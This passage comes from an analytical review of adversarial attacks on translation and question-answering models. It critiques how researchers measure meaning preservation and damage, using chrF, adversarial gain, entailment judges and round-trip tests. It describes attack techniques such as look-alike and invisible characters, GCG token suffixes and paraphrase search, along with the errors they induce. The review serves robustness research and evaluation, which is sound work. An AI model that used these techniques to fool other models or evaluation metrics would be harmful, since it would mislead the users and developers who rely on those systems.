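The ranking depends on chrF, which could favour character swaps because a word with two swapped letters still shares most of its characters with the original, while a perfect synonym may share almost none. Michel and colleagues acknowledge this. When they measured source similarity with METEOR, which also counts synonyms and shared word stems as matches, the neighbour attack preserved the source better than character swaps did for Czech and German, but not for French.

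They therefore compared the metrics with human judgment. Annotators rated how similar two sentences were in meaning on a scale with six levels:

- 0: the meanings are completely different, or one sentence is meaningless
- 1: only the topic is the same
- 2: some key information differs
- 3: the key information is the same, but details differ
- 4: the meaning is essentially equal, with some unnatural expressions
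- 5: the meaning is essentially equal, and both sentences are well formed

Each of the 900 French pairs contained an original source and its edited form. Each version of the attack supplied 300 pairs, and equal numbers had one, two and three substitutions. In 900 of the 1,200 English pairs, annotators compared a reference with the translation of an edited source. In the other 300, they compared it with the translation of the original. Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreement.

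ChrF had the highest correlation with the ratings, at 0.586 for French and 0.497 for English. METEOR reached 0.440 and 0.478, and BLEU 0.415 and 0.357. ChrF's lead over METEOR was statistically significant only in French. ChrF was also slightly ahead of METEOR on the neighbour swaps, at 0.606 against 0.584, which is some evidence that its advantage does not come only from how it handles misspelled words.

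Even the best of the three is not accurate. A linear relation explains only about a third of the variation for French and a quarter for English, as measured by the squared correlation. Agreement was lowest for character swaps, where the correlation was 0.383 and the share explained was about 15%. This may be partly because these pairs differ little in meaning, which leaves little variation to predict. The annotators also received no instructions about typing errors, so one might give a misspelled sentence a 4 and another a 5.

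Michel and colleagues report that 90% of the French pairs that annotators rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78. The average for neighbour swaps is just below 78, and the average for character swaps is well above it. But a pair can score above 78 and still differ in meaning, as with "The flight is now cancelled" and "The flight is not cancelled", which differ by one letter.

### The missing month

Both measurements go wrong in one published example. The source was "C'était en Juillet 1969", with the reference "This is from July, 1969." The model translated it as "This was in July 1969." The attack changed the source to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which a French reader can still understand, and the output became "This is. in 1969." The translation lost the month and the sentence was broken, but Michel and colleagues list the attack as unsuccessful, with a source similarity of 54.46% and a decrease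 of 0. The sum is 0.54, far below the score of an unedited text.

The source similarity is low because the sentence is short. ChrF usually counts runs of one to six characters, and two misspellings break a large share of the runs in so few words.

The formula sets the decrease to zero because the damaged translation scores slightly higher than the original one. Its recall falls only from 0.336 to 0.327, because it loses the runs in "July" but gains those in "This is", which happens to match the reference. Since the new output is also shorter, its precision rises from 0.376 to 0.488. Combining the two, with recall weighted more heavily, gives 34.3 for the original translation and 35.0 for the damaged one.

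Human ratings could reverse this result. Suppose readers rated similarity out of 5 and gave the two sources a 4, the original translation a 4 against the reference, and the damaged translation a 2. The source similarity is then 4/5, or 0.8, and the relative decrease in target similarity is 2/4, or 0.5, so *S* is 1.3. The definition works on this example if both similarities reflect meaning, which chrF does not do here.

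### Whether the two measurements can be added

The criterion requires an edit both to preserve the meaning of the source and to destroy the meaning of the output. Even with a better metric, a sum allows one to compensate for the other. An edit with a source similarity of 0.9 and a decrease of 0.3 has an *S* of 1.2, and so does one with 0.5 and 0.7, although the second may have changed the meaning of the source. A stricter method would first exclude edits that fail a test of equivalence, such as whether each text entails the other. Michel and colleagues recommend always reporting both measurements and treat the sum as a convenience.

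Adding the two scores also assumes that a point lost in the source counts the same as a point lost in the translation. That is doubtful even when both come from chrF, because two unrelated sentences in the same language still share many letters. Suppose that unrelated sentences score 0.15 and that the original translation scored 0.57. Replacing the whole source would give a source similarity of 0.15 and a decrease of 0.42/0.57, or 0.74. The sum would be 0.89, which is below 1 even if the model translated both sources well, so an attack has to do more than proportional damage to reach the threshold.

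Mixing metrics can move an attack across the threshold. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, reran the neighbour attack on Marian, a transformer that translates English into French. Source similarity, measured with sentence embeddings, was 0.82. The translations lost 36% of their BLEU score but only 16% of their chrF score, so *S* is 1.18 with BLEU and 0.98 with chrF for the same edits and translations. The edited sentences were not always readable. One, about Oregon recruiting drivers for an experiment, became "Theve eager is Oregon, C aren enlisting 5,000 drivers in theau's biggest experiment."

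In *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023) measured the similarity between the original and altered sources, then subtracted the similarity between their translations, using the same metric for both. A result near zero means that the output changed about as much as the input, in which case, they argue, the model has faithfully translated a distorted sentence. For an attack that scrambled characters in English sentences before translation into Russian, the difference was 0.25 with chrF, 0.06 with sentence embeddings and −0.01 with BERTScore, which compares embeddings word by word.

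Either the overlap metric counted harmless rewording as damage or the embeddings missed real damage, and we can't determine which from these averages. Burnyshev and colleagues concluded that translation models are only slightly vulnerable. They also plotted input change against output change at several attack strengths, which shows the trade-off that a summed score hides.

The choice of metric matters even more once an attacker optimizes for it. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, mentions later work that used these measurements as rewards to train an attack with reinforcement learning. An attack trained that way could learn to raise *S* by exploiting flaws in chrF, without doing the damage that *S* is meant to measure.

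### Adversarial gain, a ratio instead of a sum

Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, had proposed dividing the two changes, a year before Michel and colleagues published their sum. They borrowed the idea from control theory, where engineers call a system stable if a small disturbance to its input causes only a proportionally small change in its output. For a model *f*, the gain is

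$$\beta_{\text{adv}} = \frac{D_{\text{out}}\left(f(x), f(x')\right)}{D_{\text{in}}(x, x')}$$

The two distances can be any measures that suit the task. The formula needs no reference, since it compares the new output with the model's own earlier output. It also sets no limit on the edit. An attacker may rewrite the source entirely, but must then change the output correspondingly more to get the same gain.

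If both methods used the same distances, with the source similarity equal to 1 − $D_{\text{in}}$ and the decrease equal to $D_{\text{out}}$, then *S* would exceed 1 exactly when the gain exceeds 1. But the two methods would rank attacks differently. An edit that changes the input by 0.01 and the output by 0.05 has a gain of 5 and an *S* of 1.04. One that changes the input by 0.2 and the output by 0.8 has a gain of 4 and an *S* of 1.6. The first edit ranks higher by gain, although its output has hardly changed.

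Henderson and colleagues estimated a normal level of gain from pairs of ordinary, unedited inputs instead of assuming that the threshold should be 1. For news headlines, with distances based on sentence embeddings, this "real" gain averaged 2.17. Outputs in this setting therefore tend to be further apart than inputs even without an attacker, and a threshold of 1 would flag normal behaviour. Seq2Sick's edits had an average gain of 134.62.

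That average is high largely because some denominators are near zero. In one example, the attack replaced "hamas-led" with "gaza-israel" in a report about a Palestinian prime minister who was seeking the release of a captured soldier. The headline changed from "hamas pm insists on release of soldier" to "haniya insists gaza truce efforts continue", though the source mentions no truce. This looks like a real error, but the gain of 4,693.82 is a poor measure of its size. The embedding distance between the two sources was 0.00, and Henderson and colleagues had added 0.0001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If they had added 0.001, the gain would have been about a tenth as large. Thirty such cases among a thousand would produce an average of 140.

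The embeddings were unreliable in less extreme cases too. In a sentence about South Korea's handball team, the attack replaced seven words with "beef", and the measured distance was only 0.15. Another edit replaced "games" with "periods" in a sentence about the leading scorers in the Bundesliga, Germany's football league. The headline changed from "games standings" to "Scorers after third-round period". Henderson and colleagues use this example to show that an output can be correct without sharing any words with the original. Yet its gain was 9.5, more than four times the normal level, so by their own measure it would count as a likely mistake.

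The denominator of adversarial gain, the distance between two inputs, has to reflect what they mean to a reader. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) proposes a different distance for comparing prompts, which measures a change to the input by how much it changes the model's output. The paper argues that the usual embedding distances ignore the model and need not track its response. Its measure helps to predict a model's behaviour, but as the denominator it would make the ratio nearly the same for every small edit, however badly the edit damaged the output.

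### Training as evidence for the criterion

Adversarial training gives some evidence for the criterion that does not depend on *S*. Michel and colleagues trained whole-word LSTMs on a mixture of original and edited sources:

$$L'(x, y) = (1 - \alpha)\, \text{NLL}(x, y) + \alpha\, \text{NLL}(x', y)$$

NLL is the ordinary training loss, the negative log probability of the reference. With α at 1, the model trains only on edited sources, and with α at 0.5, original and edited sources count equally. To save time, the attack applied the three best swaps at once instead of recomputing the gradient after each, so training took less than twice as long as usual.

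Training only on unconstrained edits, which can make the reference wrong, lowered chrF on ordinary test sentences for German and Czech, much as it had for French. The German score fell from 49.30 to 46.15 and the Czech score from 44.21 to 41.38. Training only on character swaps lowered them less, to 48.85 and 43.74. When α was 0.5, most of the harm from unconstrained edits disappeared. The French score was then 55.55 with unconstrained edits and 55.88 with character swaps, compared with 55.67 with normal training.

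Under the character-swap attack, the French models with normal training had a relative score decrease of 23.60%. Training on unconstrained edits alone made the decrease slightly larger, at 25.67%, while training on character swaps alone reduced it to 15.72%. With α at 0.5, the decrease was 24.92% for unconstrained edits and 16.08% for character swaps, so a model could gain most of the protection without losing quality on clean text.

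The drop on clean text supports the criterion more directly than the gain in robustness does. Training on misspellings prepares a model for a test on misspellings, whether or not the training edits kept their meaning. These LSTMs also treat a misspelling as an unknown token, so the training may mainly have taught them to guess a missing word from its context. Training on synonyms and testing on misspellings would have separated the effect of preserving meaning from the effect of training on the same kind of edit as the test, but Michel and colleagues trained only on unconstrained edits and character swaps.

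## When an edit keeps the meaning of the input

Michel and colleagues' criterion requires an edit to keep the meaning of the source. For a text generator, this means the edit must leave the correct outputs unchanged, and whether it does depends on the task. Morris and colleagues imagine replacing "why" with "wherefore" in a passage. The two words mean the same, so a summary of the passage need not change, but a program that labels passages as Modern or Early Modern English should change its label.

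### Look-alike characters and typing errors

Some edits change the characters in a text but not its appearance. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a paper on attacks against automatic fact-checkers, describes swapping letters for look-alikes, inserting invisible characters, and adding control characters that delete text or change its direction. If a model's vocabulary lacks these characters, the model receives unknown tokens or the wrong word parts. *Invisible Threats* (2023) cites an earlier attack in which invisible zero-width characters made Google Translate produce wrong results. The edited text looks the same to a reader as the original, so the correct translation is the same.

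Other look-alikes are easy to spot but still easy to read, such as "dem0cr@ts" and "democrāts", both from *CRYPTEXT* (2023). Translations and summaries should again stay the same. The exceptions are tasks where the exact characters matter. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) mentions fraudsters who register web addresses that look like well-known ones. If a model has to copy the links from an email, a look-alike letter in an address changes the correct output, because the edited address leads to a different site.

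Typing errors also usually keep the meaning of the input. Attackers swap letters ("demorcats"), hit a neighbouring key ("rwpublicans") or use common misspellings such as "acheive", which Roth and colleagues note are easy to collect from Wikipedia's lists. Readers correct these easily, so the correct output stays the same for most tasks, though not when the task is to list the spelling mistakes in a text. But an error can also produce another real word, and in a surname or product code, readers may be unable to tell which spelling the writer intended.

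### Synonyms and inflections

Few synonyms are interchangeable in every context. Roth and colleagues point out that synonym lists often don't account for the sense in which a sentence uses a word. In one film review, an attack called TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Morris and colleagues asked people whether such edits preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 stood for "agree" and 5 for "strongly agree". TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and another synonym attack's edits averaged 2.70.

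Even a good synonym can change the correct output for some tasks. "He died" and "he passed away" report the same event, so a one-line summary can be the same for both, but a careful translator would translate them differently.

An inflection changes a word's number, tense or person. Some attacks treat all forms of a word as interchangeable because they share a base meaning. This is reasonable for "Shall I compares thee", which is ungrammatical but still clear, though it is less reasonable when changing the ending changes a fact in the sentence.

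In *Precisely the Point*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) attacked BART, a seq2seq model they had trained to summarize news. In one article, police believed that "the aeroplane had suffered engine failure", and a sergeant who attended the crash praised the "great piloting skills resulting in no injuries". The attack changed "aeroplane" to "aeroplanes" and "injuries" to "accident". Before the edit, BART wrote that a light aircraft had crashed in a field and nobody was injured. After it, BART wrote that "two aeroplanes have crashed in North Yorkshire", one of them "landing safely on its roof".

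The two replacements change the meaning of the input, although Wu and colleagues write that they do not. "Aeroplanes" implies more than one, and "two" is a natural guess at the number. The other replacement removes the statement that nobody was hurt, so the new summary correctly omits it. It also makes the source contradict itself, since the sergeant attended a crash that was "no accident". The original summary would no longer be correct for the edited text, so the edit fails the test. The model did make an error by adding the landing on the roof, which neither version of the printed passage mentions, but it did so on a source whose meaning had changed.

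Neither of the attack's two safeguards prevented this. The first restricted replacements to a word's ten nearest neighbours in embedding space, which can easily include a plural or a related noun. The second limited the edit distance, the number of single-character changes, to 30 for each text, and the two replacements together need at most nine.

### Names and numbers

Changing a name or number in the input nearly always changes the correct translation, but it may not change the correct output for other tasks. A summary that leaves out the exact figure can stay the same, as can the answer to a question about something else in the text.

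In one disputed case, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in the input led to a German translation that gave 22°C. The example comes from *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), in which Wallace and colleagues trained a copy of a commercial translation system on that system's output and searched for harmful edits on the copy. They found that this edit also worked on Google's system in April 2020, and called the result a factually incorrect translation.

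Changing 100°F to 102°F changes the meaning of the sentence, because a correct translation must now give 102°F (about 39°C) instead of 100°F (about 38°C). Roth and colleagues note that "Save me it's above 100°F" would keep the meaning. However, the translation gives 22°C, or about 72°F, which is wrong for both versions of the sentence. It is 28°F below the original temperature, a much larger change than the 2°F increase in the edit.

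Whether a mistranslation caused by an edit that changes the source's meaning counts as an adversarial example depends on what the researcher wants to show. It is good evidence that the model mistranslates a simple sentence, but not that the model breaks when the meaning stays the same. Anyone can confirm the error by comparing the new translation with the new source.

### Paraphrases and added words

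Automatic paraphrases often change the meaning of the input. The attack in *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation using Paraphrase* (2022) therefore generates many candidates and selects one based on how well it keeps the meaning and how much it is likely to damage the translation.

*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rephrase multiple-choice questions until another model answers them wrongly. One series starts with "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" and later includes "What ancient vegetation is acknowledged as the most significant progenitor of contemporary maize?" The second question no longer asks for a wild plant, and "most significant" suggests that maize had several ancestors. The correct answer probably stays the same when there are four fixed options, but the two questions could have different answers without them.

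A change in meaning can matter more when the answer has to come from a document. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) edited questions that a model had to answer from a supplied text. One text was about an earthquake in Pohang, South Korea. Experts first blamed the Yangsan fault, but days later the weather agency named the Jangsa fault as the main cause. The attack changed "What was the initial suspected cause of the 2017 Pohang earthquake?" to "What was the leading theory for what triggered the 2017 Pohang earthquake?" The model correctly answered the original question with the Yangsan fault, but replied to the edited one that it was unable to answer. The edited question leaves out "initial", so the Jangsa fault would also be a sensible answer. According to the text, another institute blamed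 an unknown fault.

Another of their examples changes "Who are the competitors of Hercules Capital?" to "Which companies compete with Hercules Capital and belong to the same industry?" The printed passage lists kinds of competitor, such as investment banks and venture capital funds, but no company by name. The model replied that it could not answer, which is defensible for the second question.

A third example is much more convincing. The edit replaces "original purpose" with "initial intent behind the creation" in a question about a warehouse. Before the edit, the model correctly answered that the building was a granary. Afterward, it answered that the building was meant to transform the technology of concrete silos. The two questions mean the same thing, so the change in the answer is the model's fault.

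Attackers can also leave the question unchanged and add text at the end. Sharma and colleagues tested an attack that appends at most three tokens. They treat the edited question as equivalent to the original because the tokens add no content or assumptions. In one case, the attack added only the letter "A" after the question about the Pohang earthquake. The model continued as if it were completing a multiple-choice test, invented further options and chose water injection by a geothermal plant. A person would ignore the stray letter, so the correct answer is the same. But if the task were to continue the text, a list of options would be a plausible continuation, since "A" often introduces the first one.

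### Similarity and equivalence

Semantic similarity is a matter of degree, while semantic equivalence is a yes-or-no relation. Liang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a school equation, judging several versions of the question as follows.

| Version | Prompt | Equivalent | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | What is the value of p in 24 = 2p? | yes | yes |
| Rewording | If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p? | yes | yes |
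| Meaning shift | What is the value of p in 24 = 3p? | no | yes |
| Trivial | Respond falsely: What is the value of p in 24 = 2p? | no | yes |
| Gibberish | What is the value of p in 24 = 2p? with@Now"! | unclear | no |

Apart from spaces, the version with 24 = 3p shares 24 of its 25 characters with the original, and in both the task is to find p in a short equation. Most measures would rate them as very similar, yet the answer changes from 12 to 8. The rewording looks much less like the original but has the same answer for the same reason. A similarity score can therefore rate the edit that changes the meaning as closer to the original than the one that keeps it.

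The trivial prompt asks for a false answer, so a model that gives one has followed its instructions. The gibberish prompt is harder to classify. Without its last few characters, it is the original question, and Liang and colleagues mark it as both equivalent and not equivalent. The added "A" in the earthquake question is a shorter edit of the same kind. Sharma and colleagues counted the edited question as equivalent to the original, so the two groups might disagree about some suffixes.

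### Tests for equivalence

The cheapest test uses an embedding threshold. The researcher compares the embeddings of the two whole texts and accepts the edit *x′* of a source *x* if

$$S(x, x') \geq \epsilon$$

where *S* is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings and ε is a threshold. A cosine of 1 means that they point in the same direction. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose the thresholds for their stricter version of TextFooler, and settled on 0.9 for single words and 0.98 for sentences. Average ratings for preserving meaning then rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on three datasets, so people now broadly agreed that the edits kept the meaning.

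However, an embedding model can be wrong too. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, Morris (2020) attacked two similarity measures directly by replacing words with their opposites. In one example, "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down", and the similarity score did not reflect the change. Morris calls this a second-order adversarial example, because the mistake is in the model that checks the edit, not the model under attack. Second-order examples were less than half as common as first-order ones in these experiments. Morris also notes that replacing one word affects the score less in a longer text. A threshold that works for single sentences may therefore let through a changed fact in a news article.

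Sharma and colleagues measured how many edits pass a similarity threshold but fail a stricter test. They attacked two small models with GCG, a method that uses gradients to replace tokens, at six thresholds from 0.75 to 0.99. They then used a language model to check whether the successfully edited questions were equivalent to the originals. At thresholds up to 0.95, the attack appeared to succeed on 92% to 100% of questions, but at most 15.4% remained after the equivalence check. At 0.99, the check reduced the success rate from 80.0% to 20.0% for one model and from 83.3% to 16.7% for the other.

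The check thus rejected 75% and 80% of the apparent successes even at the strictest threshold. The paper reports rejection rates of 60.0% and 66.7%, but these are the differences between the success rates before and after the check. The percentages are all consistent with samples of only 12 to 15 questions, so one or two questions could change which threshold looks best. Still, the gap between similarity and judged equivalence is large at every threshold.

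The stricter test is entailment in both directions. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For an original query *q* and its edit *q′*, Sharma and colleagues write

$$\text{Eq}(q, q') = \text{Entail}(q \Rightarrow q') \wedge \text{Entail}(q' \Rightarrow q)$$

where ∧ means "and". One direction is not enough. "The bridge closed on Monday after a fire" entails "The bridge closed on Monday", but an edit from the second to the first adds a cause, and a summary could now include it. Wu and colleagues reported an average entailment score of 83.6 for their edited articles towards the originals, which doesn't rule out additions of this kind.

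Questions are neither true nor false, so entailment between them needs some interpretation. A natural one is that an answer to the first question also answers the second. Liang and colleagues give their checker, a language model, a longer list of conditions. It accepts a new question only if all five hold:

- The two questions entail each other.
- The new question adds no information beyond the original and its answer options.
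- It omits no essential information.
- It preserves the original meaning.
- It has the same correct answer.

The conditions overlap, but the last one would be too weak on its own. "What is the value of p in 36 = 3p?" is a different question but also has the answer 12. The second condition is specific to multiple-choice tests, because it lets the new question use information from the options. Liang and colleagues also give the checker the correct answer to make its task easier.

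Sharma and colleagues' instructions to their judge are similar but allow new information if it is important to the question and doesn't contradict it. This seems inconsistent with entailment in both directions, and it may explain how "belong to the same industry" got through. The instructions are stricter in ruling out questions that ask for different details, such as a percentage in one and a ratio in the other.

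The judge also receives only the two questions, not the document. For the Pohang earthquake, the questions do not show that the initial suspicion and the later explanation were different. The judge would need the text containing the correct answer to determine whether that answer has changed.

### How well automatic judges agree with people

Liang and colleagues compared their checker, GPT-4.1-Mini, with two human annotators. The checker accepted every pair of questions that either annotator considered equivalent, so its recall was perfect. Its precision, the share of the pairs it accepted that the annotator also accepted, was 0.774 for one annotator and 0.677 for the other.

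The paper does not give the number of pairs, but its figures fit a sample of 52, of which the checker accepted 31. The two annotators would then have rejected 7 and 10 of those 31. With so few pairs, the true rates could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. For an attack, accepting a changed question is worse than rejecting a good paraphrase, because the attack may then count a correct answer as a model error. Rejecting a good paraphrase only removes one candidate from the search.

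Liang and colleagues also report that SECA's final prompts had an average equivalence error of 0.00 on each of the three models in their main comparison. A prompt's error is 0 if the checker accepts it and 1 if the checker rejects it. But the search had already used the same checker to discard every candidate that failed, so the average would be near zero however many mistakes the checker made. The result is evidence that the filter worked as designed, but not that people would consider the prompts equivalent.

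If the precision in the human comparison also held for the final prompts, the annotators would reject 23% or 32% of them. It may not hold, because the sample can't have been drawn from the final prompts. The checker rejected 21 of the 52 pairs in the sample, whereas the final prompts had all passed. The true share could be higher, because the search keeps the candidates that most favour the wrong answer, and a change of meaning that the checker misses can make a candidate do so. It could also be lower, because SECA returns the original question when it finds nothing better.

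Sharma and colleagues had two annotators check their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on a random sample of 150 examples. For equivalence, the judge's Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement) was 0.680 with the first annotator and 0.639 with the second. Its precision was 0.815 and 0.893 respectively, so the annotators disagreed with 18.5% and 10.7% of the examples it judged equivalent.

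The two annotators agreed with each other (kappa 0.634) slightly less than either agreed with the judge, so the judge was about as reliable as another person with the same instructions. Their kappa was higher, at 0.792, when they decided whether an answer was faithful to the document, so equivalence seems harder to judge. Both automatic judges are small models from 2025, and newer ones may apply the criteria better. But a better model can't resolve the disagreement that comes from the criteria themselves, such as whether "leading theory" means the same as "initial suspected cause".

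### Whether an edit has to go unnoticed

An edit can keep the meaning and still be obvious, like "dem0cr@ts", or change the meaning without attracting attention, like "102°F". Researchers disagree about whether an adversarial text has to escape notice as well as keep its meaning. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) reviews the debate. Chen and colleagues argued in 2022 that the text doesn't have to escape notice. Someone who wants to get an insult past a content filter needs readers to understand the insult, but doesn't care whether they notice the odd spelling.

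Tonni and colleagues reply that a human reader's impression matters in other situations. A fake product review has to get past a filter and also convince shoppers, and a phishing email has to look like a real one. Dyrmishi and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that attacks on systems that interact with people should produce valid and natural text. They call text valid if people see the same relevant meaning in it as in the original, and natural if people believe a person wrote it.

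Morris and colleagues ask only that an edited text not look suspicious to someone who reads it without the original. Whether it does depends on the setting, since a sentence that is normal in a child's homework may look strange in an academic paper. In some settings the condition doesn't apply. People who download an illegal copy of a book may know that someone has altered the file to avoid detection, and not mind as long as they can read it.

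To measure how suspicious the edits looked, Morris and colleagues mixed original and edited film reviews and asked people which ones a computer had altered. For TextFooler's edits, people were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The stricter limits on meaning and grammar made the edits harder to notice, and accuracy fell to 58.8%.

Tonni and colleagues consider a yes-or-no judgment of whether a text looks suspicious too coarse. In a review that began "graced with the kind of social texture", one attack changed "graced" to "gaced", which looks like an ordinary typo. Another produced "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike". Both edits are visible, but the second is much more likely to make a reader suspect a machine. They therefore collected ratings of suspicion on a scale and trained a model to predict them. An attack can use this model to select less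 suspicious edits.

For developers who test their own models, it is more useful to ask whether real users would write such an input. Liang and colleagues therefore require coherent wording, even when a garbled prompt would keep its meaning. They measure coherence by perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model, and count only the amount above 60 as an error. But users also make typing errors, and a test that excludes every clumsy prompt would miss failures they encounter.

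## Whether the meaning has to be kept: the round-trip test in translation

Michel and colleagues' definition excludes any edit that changes the meaning of the source. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* that translation attacks should not have to preserve that meaning.

### The case against the old reference

They start by arguing that a small edit can easily change the meaning, because a word's neighbours in embedding space can include its antonyms. Excluding such edits would also hide real failures. In October 2020, a user reported that Google Translate gave the same Chinese sentence for "John Biden just win the election" and "John Biden just lost the election". The second translation is wrong, but the edit reversed the meaning, so a definition that requires the meaning to be kept excludes this case. Comparing the output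 with the reference translation of the original sentence wouldn't reveal the error either, because the output had not changed.

When an edit changes a sentence's meaning, the original reference translation is the wrong standard for judging the output. In one Chinese sentence, a conference chairman credited "high and new technologies" with the development of several countries. The edited sentence credited "high-level leadership" with their growth. The model translated both changes correctly, but the translation's BLEU score against the original reference fell from 39.20 to 2.86. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a translation of an edited sentence should be compared with the edited sentence itself.

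This is a good reason not to use the old reference after an edit changes the meaning, but researchers could also discard such edits with a test of equivalence. Allowing them lets researchers count errors like the one about the election, but someone then has to determine the correct translation of the edited input.

### Translating there and back

Nobody has a human translation of a sentence that an attack has just invented. Zhang and colleagues therefore translate the output back into the source language and compare the result with the edited source. Let *f* be the model under attack and *g* a backward model. The adversarial effect of changing *x* to *x′* is

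$$E(x, x') = \text{sim}\left(x, g(f(x))\right) - \text{sim}\left(x', g(f(x'))\right)$$

where sim is BLEU. An edit counts as adversarial if *E* reaches a chosen threshold, the edited sentence is close to the original, and the model handled the original well.

The test would probably miss the election example. Both English sentences have the same Chinese translation and therefore the same back-translation. If the back-translation is "John Biden just won the election", it differs from each input by one word in the same position, so the two BLEU scores are equal and *E* is zero.

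BLEU's weakness with paraphrases also affects round trips. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) gives the example "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly," which came back from German as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately." The meaning survived, but the round trip had a BLEU score of only 14.99 and ranked 1,947th of 1,997. Its similarity score based on sentence embeddings was 98.07.

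Zhang and colleagues built an attack that searches for edits with a large *E*, using only the models' outputs. For each word, it considers the ten nearest neighbours that fit the grammar. It makes the most damaging replacements until it has changed 20% of the words, then tries to improve the selection by undoing some and choosing others. On Chinese sentences that a transformer translated into English, the attack reduced the reconstruction score by 95.6% on average, compared with 48.6% for random replacements.

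Edits found on the transformer also transferred to commercial systems, lowering the reconstruction score from 41.81 to 17.30 for Baidu's translator and from 38.15 to 14.68 for Bing's. All these results depend on the backward model as well as the model under attack, and the search favors edits that make either one fail.

### Which model made the error

Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, object that a poor reconstruction does not show which model made the error. *SemMT* (2020), a paper on testing translation software, had mentioned the same concern. In Lai's example, an edit replaces "huge" with "light" in a Chinese sentence meaning "Aegis is a huge warship". The attacked model correctly wrote "Aegis is a light warship", but the backward model turned "light" back into the Chinese word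 for "huge", so the round trip failed even though the translation was right.

Zhang and colleagues had tried to prevent such errors by fine-tuning the backward model. For Chinese, they fine-tuned it on the same collections of sentences they attacked, and it reached a BLEU score of 82.94 when translating the human references back. Lai and colleagues report that the problem remained. The fine-tuning may even contribute to it, since a model that has learned to reproduce the original sentences could restore a word that the edit had removed.

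Lai and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a reconstruction can go badly wrong:

| Forward translation | Backward translation | Adversarial for the attacked model? |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | yes |
| wrong | wrong | yes |
| right | wrong | no |

The score can also fall when both translations are right, as in the sentence about students' behaviour. Differences in grammar between the languages can cause this too. *SemMT* points out that Chinese nouns have the same form in the singular and plural, so an English plural may come back as a singular even if neither model makes a mistake.

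Conversely, a round trip can conceal an error in the forward translation. In an example from Moon and colleagues, the forward model shortens "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim", and the backward model restores the full name. In *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022) show that a word the forward model leaves untranslated can also come back unchanged and receive a perfect score. This was a common problem with older statistical systems. The neural systems they tested copied about half as many words, mostly proper names that are the same in both languages.

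### The doubly round-trip test

To identify the model at fault, Lai and colleagues add a second round trip that starts in the target language. The first part of their test is Zhang and colleagues' effect as a share of the original reconstruction score:

$$d_{\text{src}} = \frac{\text{sim}\left(x, g(f(x))\right) - \text{sim}\left(x', g(f(x'))\right)}{\text{sim}\left(x, g(f(x))\right)}$$

The second part takes the original reference *y* and the new translation $y'_M = f(x')$, sends both through the backward model and then the attacked model, and compares the losses:

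$$d_{\text{tgt}}^{\text{RT}} = \frac{\text{sim}\left(y, f(g(y))\right) - \text{sim}\left(y'_M, f(g(y'_M))\right)}{\text{sim}\left(y, f(g(y))\right)}$$

An edit is an "authentic" adversarial example if

$$d_{\text{src}} > \beta \quad \text{and} \quad d_{\text{tgt}}^{\text{RT}} < \gamma$$

The idea is that if the new translation is preserved through the second trip, the backward model must have translated it correctly, so the loss in the first trip must have come from the attacked model.

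In the warship example, the second trip would turn "light" into the Chinese for "huge" and return "Aegis is a huge warship". This differs from the trip's starting sentence, so the test can reject the example.

But the second condition also excludes cases that Lai and colleagues consider adversarial. If both models fail, the new translation will probably fail the second trip, and the test then discards a real error by the attacked model.

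Even with a perfect backward translation, the test may reject a real adversarial example, because the second trip ends with the attacked model, which can fail again. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it to affect few examples, but they do not count them. The test probably rejects some kinds of error more often than others. If the model translates "light warship" as "huge warship", its output is a normal sentence that can easily survive another round trip. A garbled output such as "This is. in 1969." is less likely to survive, so the test may discard some of the most serious failures.

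### What the thresholds let through

For Chinese to English, Lai and colleagues set β to 0.01 and γ to 0.5, so a reconstruction score only has to fall by more than 1%, for example from 60 to 59, to meet the first condition. They describe adversarial examples as causing a large drop, but this threshold does not require one.

The first condition, the single round-trip test, excluded few of the sentence pairs they edited from the training data. Of 1,252,977 pairs, 1,236,485 (98.7%) passed. The models had trained on the original sentences, which probably made those easier to reconstruct than the edited versions. Adding the second condition left 956,308 pairs (76.3%). For English to German, where both thresholds were 0.5, 45.6% passed the single test and 39.9% met both conditions.

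With the Chinese-English thresholds, even an error like the one in the warship example can pass if the sentence is longer. Suppose that the original sentence and its reference have perfect round trips, and that the backward model gets one word wrong in the middle of a 20-word sentence. The sentence then keeps 19 of its 20 words, 17 of 19 pairs, 15 of 18 runs of three and 13 of 17 runs of four. Its BLEU score is

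$$\left(\frac{19}{20} \times \frac{17}{19} \times \frac{15}{18} \times \frac{13}{17}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.86$$

If the same word is the only error in both trips, each loss is about 0.14. That is above 0.01 and below 0.5, so the test counts the backward model's mistake as the attacked model's.

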